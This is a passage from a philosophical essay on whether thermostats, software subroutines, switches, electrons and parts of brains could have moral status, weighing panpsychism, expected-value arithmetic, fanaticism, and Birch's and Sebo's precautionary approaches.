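If a being can have moral status without feeling good or bad, however, the thermostat may qualify again. The blog post *Complexity is a cop-out*, whose author leans towards illusionism and thinks welfare consists in satisfied preferences, asks whether we should be nice to our thermostats. A thermostat has a goal, its set point, and sends signals to achieve it. Leaving the windows open in winter frustrates that goal. If unconscious preferences count, we don't have to show that the thermostat has experiences.

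The post argues that calling a thermostat too simple to have real preferences explains nothing, because complexity isn't what makes a preference matter. A Rube Goldberg machine, which does an easy job through a long chain of absurd steps, doesn't deserve more concern than a simpler machine that does the same job. If only complex beings matter, it must be because they have some other property that only complex things can have. We would still have to say what that property is and why it matters. Otherwise we would be reasoning like someone who has only met blue-eyed people and decides that a brown-eyed stranger doesn't matter.

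One candidate is the ability to regard a goal as worth pursuing. Chalmers's Vulcans have this, since they advance science because they think it is important. Smithies argues that a being without feelings has nothing to justify what it does. His example is Radioman, Warren Quinn's character who turns on every radio he can without wanting to hear anything. Smithies says Radioman has no good reason to do this and doesn't really want to. Chalmers thinks Radioman does want to turn on radios, and that this gives him at least some reason to. But he says Vulcans are not much like Radioman, because they judge their goals to be important. A conscious thermostat would at best be like a much simpler Radioman, acting without judging its goal to be important.

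The thermostat's dial helps show why regarding a goal as worth pursuing might matter. When the room is at 17 °C and the set point is 20 °C, we can close the gap by heating the room or by turning the dial down to 17. Either change meets the thermostat's goal. But if a composer is struggling with a symphony, we can't help her by giving her a pill that makes her stop caring about music. She thinks the symphony is worth finishing, so she would lose something if she stopped caring. The thermostat has no view about whether its set point is worth reaching, and it is hard to see what it would lose when someone turns the dial.

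This would be a reason other than simplicity to exclude the thermostat. It wouldn't exclude human babies, who don't evaluate their goals either, because babies can feel pain and pleasure. Anyone who insists that every goal counts for something would need to explain why the marble's tendency to roll to the bottom of the bowl isn't a goal too.

### Adding features to a game character

Words such as "goal" and "preference" are vague, so Muehlhauser tests his judgements on computer programs, where he knows what each part does. He uses *MESH: Hero*, a puzzle game in which the player guides the Hero to an exit. One enemy, the Worm, looks up the Hero's position at every step and moves one square closer if it can. Muehlhauser judges that the Worm has no moral status, even though we could say it has the goal of reaching the Hero. He then imagines giving the Hero more and more abilities.

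| Version | What the programmer adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Hero plans its own route to the exit by searching through possible moves |
| 2 | It detects only what is in its line of sight, and explores until it knows enough to find a route |
| 3 | Movement is smooth, and the Hero checks the outer layer of its body for contact every millisecond |
| 4 | One in every hundred points on that layer detects damage, and contact there makes the Hero move away |
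| 5 | A health score starts at 1,000 and drops by 1 for contact at the surface and by 5 for contact deeper inside, and the Hero dies at 0 |
| 6 | The damage detectors send signals to a "brain" in the Hero's head, which triggers the movement away |

Muehlhauser doesn't think any of these versions of the Hero is conscious or has moral status. But the first version could store the fact that an obstacle had blocked its route to the exit, and Carruthers thinks a creature can be harmed if it believes its desire has been frustrated. The sixth version seems to have several of the features that the biologist Victoria Braithwaite used to argue that fish are conscious, including damage detectors that send signals to a brain. Muehlhauser guesses that neither Carruthers nor Braithwaite would accept the Hero as an example, and asks what a program would need before they did.

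The exercise is a good way to find out what people mean by their criteria. It is weaker evidence about which programs matter, because his verdict never changes. The added features may make no difference, or we may judge any program to be unconscious once we can see how it works. Tomasik's man on the street would likewise wrongly judge a human brain to be unconscious if he were given a complete description of it.

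Muehlhauser does begin to worry in two situations. The first is when the program is too complicated for him to trace, such as one that learned to play from millions of games. This fits the suspicion that he says "no" partly because he can see the mechanism. The second is when he can trace what the program does and it seems to explain the details of his own experience. He once mentally sketched a program that seemed as though it might do this, but he calls this conclusion very speculative and gives it little weight.

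### Arguing backwards

Some people are more confident that thermostats don't matter than they are of any theory of consciousness. They can turn the original argument round:

1. If theory T is true, thermostats have experiences.
2. Any being that has experiences has moral status.
3. Thermostats have no moral status.
4. So T is false.

Morozov's *The Normative Problem for Panpsychism* discusses the problem that arises from combining panpsychism with the view that experience gives a thing special moral status. Philip Goff accepts a consequence of this kind, saying in Nautilus' *A Clash of Perspectives on Panpsychism* that if panpsychism is true, trees have value in their own right and chopping one down has immediate moral significance.

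In *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*, Shevlin suggests that such consequences bother people because "conscious" is a thick concept, one that evaluates a thing as well as describing it, as "cruel" does. People may happily say that a simple robot has attention, learning or memory, but they find it harder to accept that it has moral status.

The backwards argument goes further and treats a moral intuition as evidence about minds, which is doubtful. If we learned that thermostats were in agony whenever a room was cold, most people would start to care about them. This suggests that we are sure thermostats don't matter because we are sure they feel nothing. If so, the third premise gives no new evidence against the theory. Someone who thinks thermostats wouldn't matter even if they had experiences has an independent reason for the third premise, but has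 given up the second. The backwards argument therefore seems to add very little to the ordinary intuition that thermostats feel nothing.

How far, then, should we trust that intuition? Roelofs and Buchanan (2018), in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, describe a ranking that most people seem to share of how likely things are to be conscious. Waking adult humans are at the top, followed by mammals and birds, then fish and flies, then plants and bacteria, with rocks and radiators at the bottom. They don't think panpsychists can simply dismiss this ranking, because we judge that a rock feels nothing using the same ability that lets us see that a friend who falls over and cries is in pain.

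They argue instead that our judgements that something is conscious are generally reliable, but our judgements that something isn't conscious are not. We conclude that something is conscious only when we notice a state we recognise from our own lives, such as pain, fear or desire. If a thing had only experiences completely unlike ours, we would notice none of them and wrongly conclude that it wasn't conscious.

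This would weaken our reason to deny that a thermostat has any experience, but not our reason to deny that it suffers. Suffering is familiar to us, so with enough effort we should be able to recognise it. Roelofs and Buchanan admit that there could be alien states that matter just as much. But they say that, for all we know, the number of salt crystals in existence could be the only thing that matters, and that we can't do anything sensible about such possibilities.

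Their argument works well for animals, which can flinch, cry out or protect a wound, but it is less convincing for a thermostat, which can only switch a heater on or off. A patient who is awake but completely paralysed during surgery may be in terrible pain without showing it, and a thermostat would have no way to show pain either. We know the patient can suffer because they have a working human brain. The thermostat's lack of anything like the machinery of pain is better evidence that it can't suffer than its lack of pain behaviour.

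Panpsychists who think that everything is conscious have to decide whether destroying a thermostat, or any other conscious thing, is wrong in itself. Roelofs and Buchanan describe three answers and don't choose between them. One is that destroying a conscious thing is morally neutral if it has no goals and finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant. On this answer, destroying a thermostat is morally neutral, provided that its set point doesn't count as a goal.

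Another answer is that breaking something never destroys consciousness, because the wreckage is conscious too, and that changing the form of consciousness is neutral unless thoughts, feelings or goals are involved. But this also implies that an animal's death is bad only because of the pleasures it loses, the preferences it leaves unsatisfied and the grief it causes, which not everyone will accept. The answer also doesn't help panpsychists who think a whole thermostat can be conscious but a heap of its parts can't, since on their view smashing the thermostat would end an experience.

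The remaining answer is that everything conscious has some moral status, but the richer lives of animals usually count for more. An animal could then eat plants without doing wrong, and we could presumably scrap a thermostat for a good reason.

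## How much vast numbers of simple systems would matter

Simple systems probably don't matter morally, and each would matter very little if it did, but together they could still be important if there were enough of them. If a thermostat had slight moral status, almost any human interest would outweigh it, but simple systems vastly outnumber people. One large computer chip has about 100 billion transistors, each of which works as a switch, and a human body contains more than 10²⁸ electrons.

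We already multiply small risks by the number of people exposed to them. If a food additive has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each person who eats it, and 100 million people eat it, we should expect about 100 deaths, even though the risk to each person is small. To calculate the expected moral weight of simple systems, we would multiply the number of systems by the chance that each one feels anything, and then by how much each would matter if it did.

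### Small agents inside large programs

Tomasik coined the term "suffering subroutines" in 2011, two years after he learned from Carl Shulman that such things might matter morally. A subroutine is a part of a program that does one job, such as sorting a list. In an introduction on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes subroutines as little agents with very simple goals. They take in information, process it and produce a result. He thinks this differs only in degree from what people do, so a subroutine might suffer very slightly when something frustrates its goal.

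An operating system sometimes stops a process before it has finished. This may be best for the computer as a whole, but the process is too simple to understand that. Tomasik thinks its preference not to be stopped matters "to a vanishing degree".

A system can also be happy even if its parts are suffering. Suppose the people of China used radios to imitate the neurons of a brain, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. The citizens could be exhausted and miserable while the brain they were imitating was happy. Tomasik argues that a future civilisation of blissful simulated people might contain a lot of suffering, in parts of the simulated brains or in the software that ran them. If subroutines matter a great deal, the total amount of computation might be a better guide to how much suffering there was than the civilisation's treatment of its people.

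In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), Tomasik suggests such agents may be hard to avoid. An advanced AI working on string theory might set up research teams that compete for computing time, and each team might contain smaller competing processes. He compares this with news stories that compete for airtime until one reaches the whole country, which is roughly how global workspace theory describes consciousness. The comparison shows how common this kind of organisation is, but not that it is enough for experience, which many workspace theorists would deny.

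It is also unclear how to count the frustrated goals. Suppose 20 processes write to the same part of a hard disk, one after another. If each process's goal is for its own data to stay there, 19 of them fail, but if the goal is only for some data to be there, all 20 succeed. Tomasik accepts that the count depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of description, so it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the suffering of subroutines even roughly.

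He is undecided whether enormous numbers of subroutines would deserve much moral weight. He doesn't have much sympathy for present-day software, but he has more for AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, taken as a whole, and more still for insects.

### A letter from the visual cortex

Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism’s problem of evil?*, argues that panpsychists, who have mostly looked for neglected subjects in plants and rivers, should also look inside the human body. Much of the article is an imaginary letter from "Vincent", Coleman's visual cortex. Vincent calls himself a slave because he has to process whatever his owner looks at, can't choose when to stop, and never gets to act for himself.

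Vincent complains that he has the wrong kind of life for a mind like his, though he doesn't claim to be in much pain. He has several billion neurons, many more than a cat, but the cat has a body and a life of its own. Coleman calls this objective suffering and thinks that even a contented slave can be badly off. He adds that the brain's circuits for pain, nausea and sadness may suffer in the ordinary sense.

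The article's main question is how a panpsychist who believes in a good God can explain why God would create so many trapped subjects. But if these subjects exist, their welfare is a moral problem for atheists too.

A panpsychist could say that only particles and whole organisms are subjects. Coleman considers this too convenient, because a rule that excluded the visual cortex for not being complex enough would exclude cats too. He also rejects integrated information theory's exclusion rule as ad hoc. He points out that the visual cortex doesn't have to share any experiences with the person it belongs to. It could have experiences of its own, while copies of their contents appear in the person's mind.

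The letter makes Vincent's situation seem worse than we have reason to think it is, because it gives him abilities that, as far as we know, a visual cortex lacks. He can write, read philosophy, envy people who have friends, and compare his life with theirs. It is also hard to see why something that has never wanted a body would be worse off without one. Coleman answers that being suited to agency in principle is what matters. He cites an experiment in which researchers connected ferrets' visual inputs to their auditory cortex, which rewired itself so that the ferrets could see. This shows that a piece of cortex can take on a new function within an animal, but not that it could live a life of its own. Even if Coleman is right about Vincent, the argument would not extend to a switch, which isn't suited to any richer life.

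Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, calculate how many subjects like Vincent we should expect. A chicken's brain has 220 million neurons. If that many are enough for a subject, the 86 billion in a human brain could make up about 400 subjects. Two further things would have to be true: that such parts would be conscious on their own, and that they stay conscious inside a larger brain. If each has a 20% chance, the expected number of subjects in a human brain is

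0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17.

Some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons. If we give a 5% chance to the assumption that 10,000 neurons are enough for a subject, and the same chance to each of the other two assumptions, the expected number of subjects rises to about 1,076. Raising all three guesses to 20% makes it 64 times larger, or about 68,800.

Fischer and colleagues think the real probabilities are very low. Even if a fruit fly is conscious, we can't infer that a piece of human brain with the same number of neurons is conscious too, because evolution shaped the fly's brain to control a whole fly and the piece of human brain to make a small contribution to what a human does.

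### A hundred billion switches

We can do a similar calculation for switches, using invented numbers. Suppose there are 10¹¹ switches, each has a one-in-a-million chance of feeling something, and a switch that feels matters a billionth as much as a human. Their expected weight is

10¹¹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁴,

or one ten-thousandth of a human. If a switch that feels matters a millionth as much as a human instead, the total is 0.1. A data centre with a million such chips would then count for as much as a city of 100,000 people.

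| Chance that a switch feels | Weight if it does, compared with a human | Expected weight of 10¹¹ switches |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | One trillionth | 10⁻¹³ humans |
| One in a million | One billionth | 0.0001 humans |
| One in a million | One millionth | 0.1 humans |
| One in a thousand | One thousandth | 100,000 humans |

Nobody has measured the chance that a switch feels something or the weight its feeling should get. We can't estimate the chance from past cases, because we have no record of switches that turned out to feel something and others that didn't. For the weight, we have no unit for comparing a switch's feeling with a human's. The multiplication is correct in every row, but the answer depends almost entirely on the guesses we started with.

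### One theory decides for all of them

Another difference is that the additive's effect on one diner is nearly independent of its effect on the next, so with 100 million diners we can be confident that close to 100 will die. But if the switches all work in the same way, the correct theory of consciousness presumably gives the same answer for all of them. The table uses the first set of numbers, with a weight of a billionth.

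| | If the chances were independent | If one theory decides for all |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely result | About 100,000 switches feel something | No switch feels anything |
| Total weight in that case | About 0.0001 humans | 0 |
| Chance that all of them feel something | Practically zero | One in a million |
| Total weight if they all do | 100 humans | 100 humans |
| Expected weight | 0.0001 humans | 0.0001 humans |

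The expected weight is the same in both columns, but in the first we would be almost certain that a tiny amount was at stake. In the second, the switches almost certainly don't matter at all, with a very small chance that they matter as much as 100 people.

A theory that attributes feelings to switches would probably attribute them to many other things too. Fischer and colleagues argue that the more confident we are in theories that allow for subjects inside our brains, the more likely we should think it is that mites and ants are conscious. There are about 2 million mites on the average human body and about 20 quadrillion ants in the world. So someone who takes the switches seriously because of such a theory should probably worry about insects first.

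Electrons are an even bigger problem. If we gave each electron the same chance and weight as a switch in our first example, the electrons in one person's body would count for more than a thousand times as much as all the people on Earth. Tomasik likewise says that if a thing matters whenever it acts as though it had a preference, we should worry far more about fundamental physics than about software. We could avoid this result by giving electrons a much lower weight, but we would need a reason other than disliking the result.

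### Whether suffering is likely in such simple things

Vinding argues in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent* that we have evidence against suffering in bacteria and particles. People with certain genetic conditions seem never to feel pain or never to suffer. Their brains are full of particles, cells, electrical signals and information processing, so none of these seems to be enough for suffering. The same argument applies to anyone who feels fine at the moment.

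One objection is that these people's brains might be suffering in ways they can't notice. Vinding replies that the experiences they do notice also depend on particles, cells and signals, and those experiences contain no suffering.

This is a good reply to constitutive panpsychists, who hold that a person's experience consists in the experiences of particles. If those particles were all suffering, we would expect the person to feel it. The reply is weaker if parts and wholes have separate experiences. Someone in a cheerful crowd can have a toothache that we couldn't detect from the crowd's mood. Similarly, a person could feel fine even if the particles in their brain were suffering.

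Vinding also points out that suffering in animals depends on particular genes and brain structures. If simple processes were enough for suffering, we would expect it to accompany a much wider range of processes. He compares suffering to wanting to go to a Taylor Swift concert to share it on Instagram. Nobody is agnostic about whether electrons want this, because we know that wanting it takes a complicated brain. He thinks suffering also depends on complicated structures, although this is less obvious.

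He admits that suffering is a much broader category than this desire, which involves concepts such as a concert and an audience. Suffering may not involve any concepts. But his argument doesn't require the two to be equally complicated. We know of specific structures that seem to matter for suffering in animals, and switches have nothing like them, so we should at least think it less likely that switches suffer.

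Even a panpsychist can agree with Vinding that suffering requires something like a brain, because unpleasantness may be a blend of elements that aren't themselves unpleasant. *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?* (Roelofs and Kuske, 2024) compares these elements to Freud's raw excitations, which the mind has to organise before the drive towards pleasure can govern them.

None of this makes the chance exactly zero. If Vinding's arguments convinced us to lower it from one in a million to one in a billion, the expected weight would be a thousand times smaller, but a thousand times as many switches would offset that reduction.

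### Good feelings might cancel out bad ones

It is unclear whether the thermostat's three-degree gap would feel good or bad, and the same doubt applies to software. Tomasik gives the example of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route between two points in a network. The algorithm might be happy because it almost always succeeds, or unhappy because it spends nearly all its running time without having found the answer. Its steady progress might also be pleasant, and the constant changes to its stored values might be a kind of restlessness.

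A minus sign is not a reliable sign of suffering here, just as it wasn't in the thermostat's circuit. Suppose a program that learns from rewards gets +5 for a good move and −8 for a bad one. Adding 10 to every reward changes these to +15 and +2, yet the program may behave exactly as before.

In a response to the Center on Long-Term Risk dialogue, Shulman says there can be "smiling happy subroutines too", and that he would prefer the term "sentient subroutines". If good and bad feelings are equally likely and equally strong, they cancel out. Fischer and colleagues make the same point about subjects inside the brain, for cases where we can't tell how our actions affect their welfare.

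Good and bad feelings don't cancel out for someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness. Suppose the expected weight of the switches is 0.1 humans, and their feelings are equally likely to be good or bad. If suffering counts twice as much, the good half contributes 0.05, the bad half contributes −0.1, and the total is −0.05. Tomasik says people with this view have a reason to want fewer subroutines. But their conclusion depends on the relative weight of suffering, which is another number nobody has measured.

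### Whether tiny chances should decide what we do

If we always choose the action with the highest expected value, a tiny chance can outweigh any certain benefit, as long as enough is at stake. We might have to let a child drown to slightly improve the odds for a large enough number of electrons. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Fischer and colleagues think it is a reason to give some weight to other rules, such as one that limits how much any outcome can count. If no outcome could count for more than 1,000 human lives, a one-in-a-billion chance would never be worth more than a millionth of a life, however many electrons there were.

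Cases like the food additive are a problem for people who want to ignore tiny chances. Somebody will almost certainly die, and ignoring each diner's one-in-a-million risk would mean ignoring about 100 deaths. The switches don't raise this problem if whether each one feels anything depends on whether the same theory is true, because the chance that even one of them does is then still one in a million. So we can consistently take the diners' risks seriously and ignore the switches.

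Vinding suggests another reason why vast numbers of simple systems might not matter so much. On some moral views, no amount of very mild discomfort could be as bad as one case of extreme suffering, so the discomforts of electrons could never outweigh a single case of torture. Tomasik's reply follows from his view that everything fits every mental concept at least slightly. On that view, an enemy in a video game fits "unbearable suffering" to an astronomically small degree, so even people who give extreme suffering this priority should care about the enemy slightly. But someone who agrees with Muehlhauser that an electron isn't furniture even to a tiny degree can also deny that it is in agony to a tiny degree.

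Vinding also argues that we shouldn't consider only one speculative possibility at a time. Worrying about electrons might lead to more extreme suffering in the future, by distracting people from more serious problems or by making those who want to reduce suffering look absurd. If we let a tiny chance that electrons suffer influence us, we should consider this chance too, and we have no good estimate of either.

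### Adding up overlapping subjects

In our example, we counted each switch once. If every pair of switches were also a possible subject, there would be about 5 × 10²¹ more possible subjects. With the same chance and weight as before, the total would rise from one ten-thousandth of a human to about 5 million humans, without adding any switches. We therefore have to decide which groups count as subjects before we multiply.

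We also have to decide how to treat overlapping subjects. Suppose a person and a part of their brain both feel the same pain. According to Coleman, Luke Roelofs thinks we don't have the same reasons to stop a shared pain as to stop two separate pains. Coleman replies that if there are two subjects, each experiences the pain, so we should take both as seriously as any other sufferer. He compares this to a single tumour shared by conjoined twins, where a doctor would have to advise both twins.

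The comparison works because the twins have different fears and plans, which may not be true of a brain and the same brain without one neuron. If we counted all such subjects separately, stepping on a large man's toe would be much worse than stepping on a small man's, because the large man's body contains more overlapping groups of cells, and that is hard to believe. It seems better to count a pain again only when the second subject has something more to lose, such as plans of its own that the pain disrupts.

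Tomasik has a formula for a related problem, in which one process fits several descriptions. He gives each description a plausibility, with all the plausibilities adding up to 1, and defines

value of the process = sum of (value of each description × its plausibility).

Suppose killing an enemy in a video game can be described as "frustrating a goal", and this description has a plausibility of 0.001 and a moral value of −100. If the other descriptions have no moral value, the total weighted by plausibility is −0.1. Adding descriptions can't increase the total without limit, because their plausibilities must sum to 1. But the formula applies to one process at a time, so we still have to decide how many processes there are. Tomasik asks whether "every part of my body except my nose" is a subroutine, and says he has no great solution.

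### What anyone could do differently

Even if we knew that simple systems mattered, we would often be unable to help them. We don't know what a thermostat would prefer, and we seem able to do hardly anything for electrons, which behave the same way whether we build a hospital or demolish one. So even if Gottlieb and Fischer are right that electrons with moral status would matter to a non-trivial degree, that might not change how we should act.

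We couldn't free Vincent either, because removing the visual cortex would harm its owner, and if the owner died, Vincent would die too. Coleman doubts that this solves the problem. If we couldn't breathe without killing millions of tiny conscious creatures in the air, he says, we wouldn't be indifferent. But regretting the harm wouldn't give us a way to prevent it.

We have more control over software. The Center on Long-Term Risk dialogue suggests that a designer might be able to reward an AI's research teams with pleasures of different strengths instead of relief from discomfort. This would be an easy precaution if it had no drawbacks. But adding a constant to every reward may leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so the designer might have no way of knowing which version was which.

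Running fewer unnecessary programs is also cheap and saves electricity. It would reduce suffering if the programs suffer, but remove happiness if they are happy. Research seems a safer precaution because it doesn't depend on guessing whether the feelings are good or bad, though Vinding would point out that the researchers could instead spend their time on animals that we already have good reason to think suffer.

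In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that when sentience is uncertain, precautions should be in proportion to the risk. He asks whether the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience, and whether there is enough evidence to identify risks to the creature's welfare and design precautions against them. Crabs and octopuses meet both conditions. A switch seems to fail at least the second, since nobody can say what would harm it. Birch's approach doesn't multiply by the number of systems, so 10¹¹ switches would meet the conditions no better than one.

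In *The Moral Circle* (2025), the philosopher Jeff Sebo gives more weight to numbers. He argues that a being deserves some consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it matters, and that very large populations of small beings could together matter a lot. Whether this includes switches depends on which chances are negligible. If a one-in-a-million chance is negligible, switches are excluded however many there are. Otherwise, the number of switches starts to matter, as does the number of electrons.

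Birch's approach seems more useful for simple systems because it requires us to know something about what would help them before we act. But it could lead us to overlook an enormous harm just because we didn't know how to prevent it. We are less likely to overlook such a harm with Sebo's approach, but it gives us little guidance when the chances and weights are guesses.

Fischer and colleagues start from expected value but reach a cautious conclusion about subjects inside brains. They argue that a new argument can easily change our probabilities, and the next could shift them the other way. For example, someone might argue that small brains have the most intense feelings because they have no means of dampening them. If we moved money each time our probabilities changed, we would never build anything that lasted. They recommend looking for ways to test such ideas and, until then, committing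 at most a limited share of our resources to them.
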